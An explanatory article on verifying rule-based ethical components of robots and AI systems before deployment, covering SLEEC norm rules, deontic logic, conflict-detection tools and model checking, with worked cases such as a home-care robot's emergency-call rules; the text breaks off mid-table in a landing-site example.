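# Verifying Rule-Based Ethical Decision Components of AI Systems Before Deployment

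## What a rule-based ethical component is and what can be checked

Machine ethics is the study of how computer systems can reason about right and wrong. One approach is to give an AI system an ethical component, a separate part that applies explicit moral rules to choose, rank or veto actions. People can read those rules before the system goes into service, which makes them much easier to examine than behaviour a neural network has learned from data.

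A rule-based ethical component may have to decide whether a home-care robot should call for help against its user's wishes. For example, the user has fallen, the vision software reports a person on the floor, and the user says no when the robot asks whether to call for help. Calling would override an adult's wishes in their own home, but not calling might leave them on the floor with a broken hip. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through this case for a prototype from the ALMI project, a robot that supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Under the paper's written rule, the robot calls emergency support within a few minutes unless the user refuses, and a refusal blocks the call for a set time. A nurse or the user's daughter who disagrees with the rule can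 read it and explain what is wrong with it, and an engineer can check whether the software obeys it.

### Ethics in the design and ethics in the rules

Many machines behave well without containing explicit ethical rules. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorts machines into four groups. Ethical impact agents merely have effects that matter morally, like a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and caps daily withdrawals, and aircraft equipment warns pilots when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can also do this, and they have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal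 adult humans do.

An ethical component is an attempt to build an explicit agent, usually a very narrow one. Designers attempt this because they cannot foresee every situation a robot will meet, so they cannot settle the ethics of every action in advance. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) add that because these systems are not full moral agents, the developer or deployer must make sure the reasoning is ethical.

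What a tester can check depends on where the ethics is located in the system. A tester can count the notes that come out of a cash machine, but the machine has no separate statement of its ethics to inspect. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A withdrawal limit deep in the code is plainly implicit, but the same limit in a table that bank staff can edit, with exceptions for hardship, starts to look like an explicit rule. A workable test is whether somebody could read and change the ethics without rewriting the program.

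### Written and learned ethics

Moor thought a machine might get its explicit ethics from a programmer's script, from training a neural network or from simulated evolution. Researchers call an approach top-down when people turn a moral theory or code of conduct into rules, and bottom-up when the system learns from examples. Delphi is bottom-up because its developers trained a language model on 1.7 million human moral judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) lists Delphi alongside top-down methods, which it says often struggle in complicated situations that depend heavily on context.

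That weakness is real, but accepting it makes the component possible to check. Dennis and Fisher point out that people verifying written rules can draw on decades of work on proving programs correct. A purely learned system gives probabilistic results, and any guarantee about it rests on strong assumptions. Formal proof may not be feasible for such a system, in which case it has to be tested instead.

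Many designs combine explicit rules with learning. A system might learn from data how bad various outcomes are and then apply a written theory to those numbers. It might also learn the rules and store them as explicit statements. Calinescu and colleagues use the same written rules twice, first to label compliant and non-compliant situations in the training data, and again as guardrails that constrain the trained robot while it runs. Some of these mixtures are easier to check than others. If a system learns a rule and stores it in logical form, engineers can analyse it as they would a rule drafted by a committee. If a network supplies a number to a handwritten rule, engineers can prove that the rule uses the number correctly, but they still have to test whether the number is accurate.

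### A planner proposes and the component judges

Most designs keep the moral rules separate from the planner, the part of the system that works out how to reach a goal. The planner proposes one or more actions, the ethical component ranks them or rejects some, and the system carries out one that was not rejected.

Such a component is usually called a governor, a name that goes back to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech in the late 2000s. They borrowed it from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe bounds. Their ethical governor sat between a simulated military drone's control software and its weapons. It allowed a strike only if at least one active obligation required the strike and no active prohibition, drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, ruled it out. It then searched for a weapon and a release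 point that kept collateral damage within a limit. In one simulated mission, the drone came upon enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the control software proposed an attack. The governor suppressed the attack because one of the prohibitions covered targets near cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counted as one.

A governor is attractive for verification because it can be small. Even if the planner is very large or partly learned, engineers can analyse the governor by itself as long as every relevant action has to pass through it.

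Later designs vary in what the component does with the proposals. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that sees a person walking towards danger. Its planner suggests several points where it could intercept them, a simulator predicts the outcome of each, and the governor ranks the options by Asimov's laws of robotics, which put human safety ahead of obedience and obedience ahead of the robot's own survival. Dennis and Fisher knew the laws had faults and chose them as a test code. Rules can also require an action. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrapped an enforcer around a humanoid robot that coaches diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. One of the enforcer's nine rules obliges the robot to suspend a training session and alert a nurse if the exercises cause physical problems.

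Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), give a definition loose enough to cover most of this. An ethical reasoner is a function

ER : (L × EE × A) → P(A)

Here L is the logical language that describes the situation, EE is the set of possible ethical encodings, A is the set of actions, and P(A) is the set of all subsets of A. The reasoner takes a situation, an ethical encoding and some actions, and returns the actions it permits. The ethical encoding is the written form of the ethics, such as a list of prohibitions, a ranking of principles or a table of numerical values for outcomes. All three inputs are deliberately defined imprecisely because existing systems differ so much.

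An ethical principle can rule out some actions without choosing among the rest. Juno, the smart-home program that Dennis and colleagues built on this definition, can run on a principle from Kant that nobody may serve merely as a means to an end, and this principle can only veto actions. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits both turning on the lights and evacuating the house. The researchers therefore applied the Kantian veto first and then used a sum of good and bad consequences to choose among the remaining actions. Evaluating only the veto would have missed how Juno makes that choice.

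The other detail is that Juno does nothing if the ethical reasoner permits no action. The researchers can show that every action the system performs has passed the reasoner, except this fallback. The exception is harmless in a house with the lights off, but when a user has fallen, doing nothing is one of the two options in dispute. A checker should therefore examine the fallback as closely as the rules.

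Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and concluded that ethical concerns in software work cannot be separated into a module. They focus on coding agents. An agent that adds a feature to a program also decides how long the feature keeps user data and whether it works with a blind person's screen reader, and both choices look like implementation details. They did not study robots with governors, and nobody has yet tried their recommendations with software teams. But their concern applies to such robots too, because an ethical component judges only the options it receives, as the rest of the system describes them. De Sanctis and colleagues, for example, leave a patient's severe physical emergencies to the robot's ordinary mission software rather than the ethical rules. That may be good engineering, but it means that even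 a flawless check of their nine rules would not cover those emergencies.

### Four questions to ask before release

Checking a component comes down to four questions:

- Are the rules consistent with one another?
- Does the program follow them?
- Do they give acceptable answers?
- Are the input facts true? (Input facts are the statements about the world that perception, prediction or a language model hands to the component.)

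A toy example from Dennis and colleagues helps to distinguish these. A program checks the lights in a smart home every ten minutes. If a light is on, the program adds up the value of having it off and switches it off if the total is above zero. Having the light off is worth 1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 by day and in the evening, and 0 at night, when people do not need to see. By day, switching the light off does not affect visibility, so the total is 1 and the light goes off. In the evening, switching it off makes visibility poor, so the total is 1 − 10 = −9 and the light stays on. At night, the total is 1 + 0 = 1 and the light goes off.

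Suppose one person defines evening as any time after sunset and another defines night as any time after ten. At eleven o'clock both contexts apply, so poor visibility has two values, −10 and 0. A reviewer can find this inconsistency without running the program. Juno's designers prevent it by requiring any two contexts that can hold at the same time to agree on every value they both set.

Suppose instead that the definitions are fine but a bug keeps last night's values in force the next day, so the program no longer follows its rules. Verification can find such faults by checking whether the component does what its specification says. One powerful method is model checking, an automatic search through every state that a model of the system can reach, to see whether a stated property always holds. The property here might be that the program never switches off a needed light in the evening. The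 search would run through the possible orders of day, evening and night and return a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails. In this case, night is followed by day and then evening, when the light goes on and the program switches it off. Ordinary tests only sample the possibilities, while model checking covers all those included in the model but no others.

Next, suppose somebody is reading in bed at eleven and the light goes out. They switch it back on, and within ten minutes it goes out again. The rules are consistent and the program follows them exactly, but the result is bad because whoever set the night-time values did not think of readers. Validation is meant to catch this by checking that the specification matches what the people affected want and need. Some companies use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably, so it is worth asking which one a supplier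 means. Dennis and Fisher verified that the governor built on Asimov's laws kept to the order of the laws, but stated that they had not established whether that order matched anyone's values.

Validation by testing needs a test oracle, an independent source of correct answers to compare test results with. The oracle for payroll software is the tax table, while for an ethical component it is usually a person. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposed "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its choices in dilemmas match an ethicist's. But ethicists disagree with each other, and some dilemmas have no agreed answer. Moor suggested judging the machine's justifications instead, though people can disagree about those too. This is why the question above is about acceptable answers rather than correct ones.

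Finally, a component can fail because its input is wrong, even when its rules and program are correct. If a clock runs four hours fast, it reports night at seven in the evening, and the light on the stairs goes out while someone is on them. Research on ethical components often sets this problem aside. Juno takes facts from outside as given, and Arkin's team listed accurate identification of targets as a major assumption. Before release, someone has to check that such assumptions hold for the sensors and setting the component will have.

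Doing well on one of the four questions tells you little about the others, and a bad answer to any of them can be enough to stop a release. Calinescu and colleagues take a similar view of the stages in their own process. A failure sends the team back to an earlier stage or ends the project, and they count a cancelled project as a good outcome. None of the four questions covers the prior one of whether a machine should be making the decision at all. Moor gives the example of a robot that is perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, though she would probably rather choose it herself.

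### Where such components are in use in 2026

Most published examples that fit the full definition are research robots. The ALMI robot is a prototype, and De Sanctis and colleagues tested their enforcer in simulation and then on a real robot as a proof of concept. New designs continue to appear, including one for robot arms in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026). Arkin told the robotics site Robohub that his group had developed a health care version of the original governor. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked about the military version, Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use it.

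Transplant authorities have used allocation formulas for years, ranking patients for donor organs by published scores that weigh medical urgency against expected benefit and fairness between groups. The weights directly encode ethical judgments, although few people would call the software around them AI.

Automated vehicles are harder to classify. The trolley problem has made them a common example, and their planners do give priority to goals such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law. This makes them closer to Moor's implicit ethical agents, and it is not clear that any car in commercial service has a separate component that reasons about ethics.

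AWS already sells this architecture for use around language models, though that does not show how many companies rely on it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that intercepts each request from an AI agent to an outside tool and allows or denies it under written policies. Its *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes logical checks on a model's answers that report problems but do not block anything. The rules typically concern security, compliance and decisions such as mortgage approval or insurance eligibility. A customer who wanted moral rules would have to write them.

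## Writing the rules and finding contradictions among them

Ethical guidance for AI usually consists of principles too broad for a program to apply directly. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, for example, calls for respect for human dignity, which no sensor can measure. Calinescu and colleagues propose a five-stage process for turning such principles into working software. A team lists what the machine can perceive and do, drafts rules, checks them for contradictions, builds them into the software and verifies the result. The team can draft and check the rules before anyone writes the program.

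### From principles to rules

Calinescu and colleagues call the norms SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Their process starts with the machine's capabilities because these determine which norms matter. A camera that can spot a fall can also film someone undressing, and a robot that can detect that its user is unwell needs some way to fetch help. The ALMI project team, together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, decided that the home-care robot would help cook a pasta dish and call for help after a fall or a fire. Thinking about the norms then added to the capabilities the robot needed. It would have to check whether the user was busy before announcing a meal, and whether someone lying on the floor agreed to a call for help.

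Next, a group that includes ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users picks the principles that apply and finds a measurable proxy for each. For ALMI, the proxy for autonomy is assent, which is detected by voice recognition. This is a big simplification, because someone may say yes out of confusion, or say nothing because they did not hear the question. The later logical checks do not test whether the proxy is valid, so the group has to question it now.

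The group then writes the rules in a small formal language. ALMI's rule about meals is:

```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
  unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

Names that start with a capital letter refer to events, which happen at a particular moment. Names that start with a small letter refer to measures, which are values the robot can look up at any time. The "unless" clause is a defeater, which suspends or replaces the rule in stated circumstances. A rule can also have an "otherwise" clause for what to do when a deadline passes. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to circumstances and do not set its overall goals.

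A rule can have several defeaters, in which case the last one that holds applies. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead, but if the temperature is above 35 °C, the rule requires nothing. Above that temperature, the drone may therefore film a bystander without warning, because the designers took the heat as a sign of fire and thought a fire mattered more than the bystander's privacy. The rule language also requires a time limit on every prohibition, so that no rule can disable an action permanently.

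The lawyers, ethicists and others who helped design the language strongly preferred "unless" to nested if-then-else statements, which they found harder to read. This is only weak evidence that outsiders would agree, since these people had helped choose the syntax. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, consider "unless" ambiguous and return to if-then-else. Their example is a care robot asked to open the curtains. It should refuse if the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them. In their version, the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed, keeps them closed if the user is undressed but not highly distressed, and otherwise opens them. The robot does the same thing with the curtains under both versions, but the new one omits an instruction to tell the user why the robot refused.

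It is also easy to make mistakes when translating between the two styles, because the last true condition applies in a list of "unless" clauses, while the first true one applies in a list of "if" clauses. Assadi and Inverardi's general template keeps the conditions in their original order. They rewrote the conditions in their own example, but anyone who copied the curtain rule into the template without doing so would get a robot that opens the curtains on every request, whether or not the user is dressed.

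They also replace yes-or-no conditions with degrees. In one example, a sock adds 0.12 and a hat adds 0.11 to a user's score for being dressed. The total of 0.23 is below the user's threshold of 0.8, so the robot treats the user as undressed. This lets a program work with vague words, but it moves part of the ethical judgement into the scores and the threshold, which someone then has to check.

### Rankings, numbers and the logic of obligation

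A team could write the same ethics in several quite different notations. The table shows how, using the case of the person who has fallen and may refuse help.

| Notation | The fallen user | What it handles badly | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEC rules | Call within 4 minutes unless the user refuses | How good or bad each outcome is | Most people, after a short introduction |
| Ranked principles | Safety comes before autonomy | Deadlines, and small risks set against large intrusions | Anyone |
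| Numerical values | Untreated fracture −100, overriding a refusal −10 | Duties that hold whatever the total | Anyone, though few could say whether the numbers are right |
| Deontic logic | Calling is obligatory, given a fall and no refusal | In its standard form, what to do after someone breaks a rule | People with training in logic |

These numbers are invented for illustration. With them, calling is better whenever the chance of a fracture is above 10%, since 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the designers double the penalty for overriding a refusal, the threshold rises to 20%. A strict ranking has no threshold. If safety ranks first, the robot calls at the slightest risk, and if autonomy ranks first, it never calls against a refusal. SLEEC rules fall in between. They take the level of risk into account only if the team adds a measure, such as possibleFracture, and writes a defeater that uses it.

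Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, in which Op means "it ought to be that p". An action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for running many such logics inside general-purpose theorem provers. LogiKEy can express far more than SLEEC rules can. Researchers have used it to formalise the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. The provers helped them find and fix some minor problems in the argument.

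The drawback is that users need some background in logic and must choose which deontic logic to use. Benzmüller and colleagues expect the question of which one is most suitable to stay open. The choice matters because standard deontic logic can produce a contradiction from rules that most lawyers would find unremarkable.

### What to do after someone breaks a rule

The trouble comes from contrary-to-duty rules, which state what someone ought to do once they have already failed in a duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm first pointed out the problem. Benzmüller and colleagues found an instance in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. Suppose a company holds data about Peter, who is European. In simplified form, the case is:

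1. The company ought to process the data lawfully.
2. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase the data.
3. It ought to be the case that if the company processes the data lawfully, it keeps the data. (This comes from its agreement with Peter, not from the GDPR.)
4. The company has processed the data unlawfully.

Common sense finds no difficulty here, and the company should erase the data. But standard deontic logic includes two principles that cause trouble. One, known as K, is that if "p implies q" ought to hold and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold. The other, known as D, is that p and not-p are never both obligatory. The derivation is short:

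- O(lawful), from statement 1.
- O(lawful → keep), from statement 3.
- O(keep), from those two by K.
- O(erase), from statements 2 and 4.

Keeping the data means not erasing it, so the last two lines violate D. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Benzmüller and colleagues asked their software whether someone ought to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the data, and it found a proof that someone ought to.

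The third step is faulty. The company would have a duty to keep the data if it had behaved properly, but the logic applies this duty even when it has not. A conditional obligation, written O(q/p) and read as "q ought to hold, given p", fixes this. Benzmüller and colleagues use a version from the logician Lennart Åqvist, which ranks the possible situations from better to worse. O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best situations in which p holds.

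For Peter's data, a suitable ranking puts "lawful and kept" first, "unlawful and erased" second, and the other two combinations last. All three duties hold under this ranking because the best situation overall is lawful, the best lawful situation has the data kept, and the best unlawful one has it erased. Only the duty to erase applies to what actually happened. When Benzmüller and colleagues reran their queries with the rules in this form, the software found a consistent model and no longer derived an obligation to kill Mary.

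Care robots also need rules for what to do after a violation, because they will sometimes miss a deadline or do something prohibited. An "otherwise" clause covers some of these cases. For example, a rule can require a drone to sound its alarm within two seconds and otherwise fly home, so that missing the deadline activates the fallback without any contradiction. However, *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) sets out a formal grammar in which "otherwise" can follow only a required action, never a prohibition. "Do not film the user, but if you have, delete the film" would need two rules, and a robot that filmed the user and then deleted the film would still count as having broken the rule set.

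### Four defects of a rule set

A set of rules can have defects other than contradiction. Feng and colleagues define the defects by treating a rule set R as the collection L(R) of all behaviours that obey every rule in it. A behaviour is a timed sequence of events, together with the values of the measures at each moment.

- A conflict is a situation in which no possible continuation obeys all the rules. Some rules conflict with others every time they apply, but most conflicts arise only in particular circumstances.
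- A rule is redundant if deleting it permits no new behaviour, so that L(R without the rule) = L(R).
- A rule set is insufficient if a machine could obey all of it and still do something that the stakeholders have listed as a harm. Some behaviour in L(R) then contains the harm.
- A rule set is over-restrictive if nothing in L(R) achieves some purpose that the machine is meant to serve.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* has a good example of a conflict that depends on circumstances.

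In this 2026 paper, a monitoring system is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient changes their consent. One rule requires the system to continue and another requires it to stop. Each rule is reasonable, and they conflict only if the consent changes at the wrong moment.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. This rule is redundant if other rules already make the robot signal at once and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, but not if they allow 40 minutes. In their example of over-restrictiveness, one rule makes the robot call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, and another makes it leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay with the user for half an hour.

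*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts between rules before checking for insufficiency or over-restrictiveness. No behaviour can obey conflicting rules, so the later checks would silently skip any situation in which rules conflict. The check for insufficiency covers only the harms that somebody has listed, and it is much harder to establish whether such a list can ever be complete.

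### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

Two kinds of software look for these defects. *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, which compares rules two at a time. The software translates each rule into tock-CSP, a mathematical language for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. It then combines the two rules into a process that may do only what both allow, and a model checker searches for a deadlock, a point at which the process can neither act nor let time pass. A deadlock means the rules conflict. The software skips pairs that share no events or measures. Engineers can later use the same translation to check a robot's design against the rules.

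Comparing rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. For example, the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds of starting to film near a person, and otherwise fly home. A second rule might forbid sounding the alarm in the first minute of filming, and a third might forbid flying home in the first five minutes. The drone can obey the first rule together with either ban, by flying home if only the alarm is banned or sounding the alarm if only flying home is banned. It can also obey both bans by doing neither, but it cannot obey all three rules at once.

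LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool built by Feng and colleagues, analyses the whole set of rules at once. It translates the rules into logical formulas and gives them to a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for a situation in which all the formulas are true. To test whether a rule is redundant, the tool looks for a behaviour that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If there is none, the rule is redundant. To test whether the rules are insufficient, it looks for a behaviour that obeys every rule but includes a listed harm. Any such behaviour can be shown to the stakeholders as an example. When no solution exists, the tool uses the proof of this to highlight the clauses responsible.

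Rules can still conflict even when a check finds no conflicts. Feng and colleagues detect conflicts by looking for a moment when a rule applies but other rules have already blocked its response. They state that this method misses what they call transitive conflicts, in which nothing blocks the response itself.

### What the checks found in practice

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine projects, including care robots, a forest-protection drone and a system that keeps drivers attentive. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, 15 to 39 per project. They reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them before running the tool, so the problems in the table are ones their review had missed.

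| Defect | Genuine problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

These add up to 68 genuine problems, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and its record of repairs covers 63. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 for what appears to be the same exercise with 233 rules. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but the breakdown by type still suggests that missing rules were more common than contradictory ones. The repairs fit this, since 60% of the changes added a rule and 23% refined one.

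All six false alarms came from harms that the stakeholders had described too generally. The software can show that the rules allow something, but not whether it is harmful, so the stakeholders had to discuss which alarms were real problems. For example, they had to decide whether letting patients disconnect their own health sensors was a harm at all.

The conflicts would have been hard to find by eye because each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in the project. The software took less than a minute per project on a laptop, but people spent around 140 hours developing, collecting and evaluating the case studies. The stakeholders thought they would have saved at least 10 hours by using the tool from the start instead of reviewing the rules by hand first.

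This evidence is encouraging, but there was no control group, and the stakeholders co-wrote the paper, although they did not build the tool. Kolyakov and colleagues later gave four people problems to resolve with an old and a new version of the tool. Everyone was faster with the new version, and the psychologist took less than half as long to resolve a conflict. But each person worked on different projects with the two versions, so some of the difference may come from the problems. The doctor resolved the ALMI conflict faster with the old version than either of the people who used the new one.

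### The care robot and the emergency call

ALMI's emergency rules show how much can go wrong in two short sentences. With the event CallEmergencySupport shortened to Call, Calinescu and colleagues give them as:

```
R2  when SmokeDetectorAlarm then Call within 2 minutes
R3  when HumanOnFloor then Call within 4 minutes
      unless (not humanAssents) then not Call within 4 minutes
```

If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then sounds, R3 forbids the call that R2 requires. Calinescu and colleagues write that this happens if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. They also describe the ban as lasting three minutes, although in R3 it lasts four.

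If the alarm sounds a minutes after the fall, the robot must call by minute a + 2, which is impossible if the ban lasts at least that long. With a four-minute ban, the rules clash when a + 2 ≤ 4, that is, when the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. With a three-minute ban, they would clash only if it sounded within one minute. If the alarm sounds three minutes after the fall, the robot can wait until the four-minute ban ends and still call before its deadline at minute five.

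Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict when the alarm follows the fall, because the fire deadline is then at least two minutes after the fall. A conflict is still possible if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, the robot has not yet called, and the user falls and refuses help at minute 1.5. The ban lasts until minute 2.5, but the fire deadline is minute 2. This is a conflict under Feng and colleagues' definition, and it arises whenever the fall comes between one and two minutes after the alarm. A robot that always called immediately would avoid it, but R2 does not require that.

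The shorter ban also changes the ethics, because the robot may now call one minute after a user refuses, instead of four. The users and carers who agreed to the original rule might well object. It may be better to use separate events for calling medical help and calling the fire service, since refusing an ambulance does not mean refusing a fire engine. The two rules would then no longer clash, and the four-minute ban could stay. The University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* page, which lists the robot's formal rules, describes a similar repair, in which stakeholders resolved a conflict by adding a new event, AskCallHelp.

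R3 has a second, more dangerous flaw. An unconscious person cannot assent, so "not humanAssents" is true and the robot must not call until four minutes have passed. Calinescu and colleagues class this as over-restrictiveness and say that the robot can never call for an unresponsive person, though strictly it may call once the ban ends. The rule set is over-restrictive if the robot's purpose includes calling within four minutes. It is also insufficient, because nothing requires a call after the ban ends, so the robot could leave the person on the floor indefinitely and still obey R3.

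The repair adds a measure, userResponsive, which the robot sets by asking whether the user is okay and checking for a reply. Together with the shorter ban, this gives the revised rule:

```
R3′  when HumanOnFloor then Call within 4 minutes
       unless (not humanAssents and userResponsive)
       then not Call within 1 minute
```

The rule now requires a call within four minutes if the person is unresponsive, but it still has a gap. In Feng and colleagues' version of the language, the robot evaluates the conditions when it detects the fall. If someone refuses help and loses consciousness half a minute later, the ban on calling expires after a minute, and no rule then requires a call unless the robot registers a new fall. The check for insufficiency could reveal this gap, but only if someone had listed this situation as a harm.

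Calinescu and colleagues then describe the guardrail that enforces R3′ as blocking the call unless the user assents, with an exception for a smoke alarm. The table compares the guardrail with the written rules when there is no fire.

| User on the floor | Original R3 | Repaired R3′ | Guardrail as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Must call within 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes | May call |
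| Refuses | Must not call for 4 minutes | Must not call for 1 minute | Must not call |
| Does not respond | Must not call for 4 minutes | Must call within 4 minutes | Must not call |

The description leaves out the repair, so the unconscious user would again get no help. It also gives no time limit for the ban. The smoke-alarm exception is sensible and would resolve the conflict with R2, but it appears in neither written rule, so a check of those rules would not cover it. The short summary may just be loosely worded, and the software may be correct. But an engineer who built the guardrail from that sentence would reintroduce a fault the team had already fixed.

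## Proving that the program follows its rules

An engineer can find the mismatch between ALMI's guardrail and its written rule by reading both, because each is only a few lines long. A component that ranks several actions on several measures has far too many cases to check by reading, so engineers use model checking instead.

### The procedure

Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, describes a robot with two rules. If it believes there is an obstacle, it stops, and if it believes there is a path, it follows the path. This robot is simple enough to show the whole procedure:

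1. Isolate the component. The engineer keeps the two rules and the code that applies them, and leaves out the cameras, motors and planner.
2. Replace the world with a small program, the verification environment, which supplies every combination of input facts. Two facts that can each be true or false make four combinations.
3. State the property in temporal logic, a logic with symbols for "always" and "eventually". In this case it is □( B(obstacle) → ◇stop ), which means that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it eventually stops.
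4. Run the model checker.
5. If the property fails, read the counterexample to find out why.

Suppose the programmer lists the path rule first, and the component applies only the first rule that fits. The robot behaves properly in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, it believes there is both an obstacle and a path, so it follows the path and never stops while both beliefs last. The checker returns this sequence as a counterexample, and the programmer can fix the fault by swapping the rules.

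The formulas in this section use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □p | p is true at every moment of every run |
| ◇p | p is true sooner or later in every run |
| p → q | if p, then q |
| p ∧ q | p and q |
| p ∨ q | p or q, or both |
| ¬p | not p |
| B(p) | the component believes p |
| P(p) | the verification environment has supplied p as the result of a calculation |

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that stopped an hour after detecting the obstacle would still satisfy the rule. Checking a rule with a time limit requires a model that includes a clock.

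The verification environment allows any combination of sensor readings, including nonsensical ones, so the result holds whatever the sensors report. But the number of combinations grows very quickly, and some counterexamples describe situations that could never happen.

The next three cases all use AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for programs written in terms of beliefs and goals. It runs the program to a point where the environment could supply more than one set of facts, tries one set, and later goes back to try the others. It does not search again from states it has already examined.

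### Four actions and a hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked a consequence engine, a component that predicts the outcome of each action and keeps the least harmful actions. In their scenario, a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot can intercept them at the risk of a collision. One suggested scoring gives 10 points for falling into the hole, 4 for a collision and 0 for staying safe. The engine adds up the points for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then scores the remaining actions for the robot in the same way. If one action leads to a collision and another lets the person fall while the robot stays safe, the engine keeps only the first, because 4 is less than 10, and discards the second before considering the robot's safety.

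The researchers first ran the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, one robot and two people. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that nobody fell in the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The positions on the grid caused this problem, so even an engine with perfect priorities would have had it.

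They then took the engine out of the grid and gave it four actions with no description except their predicted outcomes. There were four possible outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. Each could be present or absent for each action. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible descriptions of one action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for all four. The researchers proved this property, with the notation slightly simplified:

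```
□( B(selected(a1)) ∧ B(outcome(a1, human in hole))
     → B(outcome(a2, human in hole))
     ∧ B(outcome(a3, human in hole))
     ∧ B(outcome(a4, human in hole)) )
```

In words, if the engine selects action 1 and predicts that it will put the human in the hole, then it predicts the same for the other three actions. All four actions have this outcome in 8⁴ = 4,096 of the combinations, so the engine cannot avoid it. In the other 61,440, at least one action keeps the human out of the hole, and the engine must not select an action that puts the human in it.

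The researchers proved a similar property for the robot. If the selected action puts the robot in the hole, then every other action either does the same, puts the human in the hole, or makes the human collide with something. Together, these properties show that the engine has the intended priorities.

The proof depends on the scores. If someone mixed them up and gave 4 points for a fall and 10 for a collision, the engine would prefer letting the person fall in the hole to bumping into them, and the checker would return a counterexample with one action of each kind. A tester who tried a few scenarios might also notice this fault, but could easily miss one that appeared only when three outcomes occurred together.

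### Where the aircraft lands

ETHAN is a programming language for agents that choose the least unethical plan available. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed it, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, for an uncrewed aircraft that normally follows the Rules of the Air. If its ordinary plans run out or fail, the aircraft requests new ones from a planner, each listed with the ethical concerns it might violate. The aircraft chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans' worst violations are equally serious, it compares their other violations.

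In the landing case, the aircraft is low on fuel. The version in Dennis and Fisher ranks harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself and damage to property. There are four possible landing sites:

- an empty field, which violates nothing
- an empty public road, where landing might damage infrastructure
- a field with overhead power lines, where landing might damage infrastructure and objects on the ground
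- a field with people in it.

The verification environment varies which sites are available. Four sites make 2⁴ − 1 = 15 sets with at least one site in them:

| Where the aircraft lands | Sets of available sites |
|---|---|
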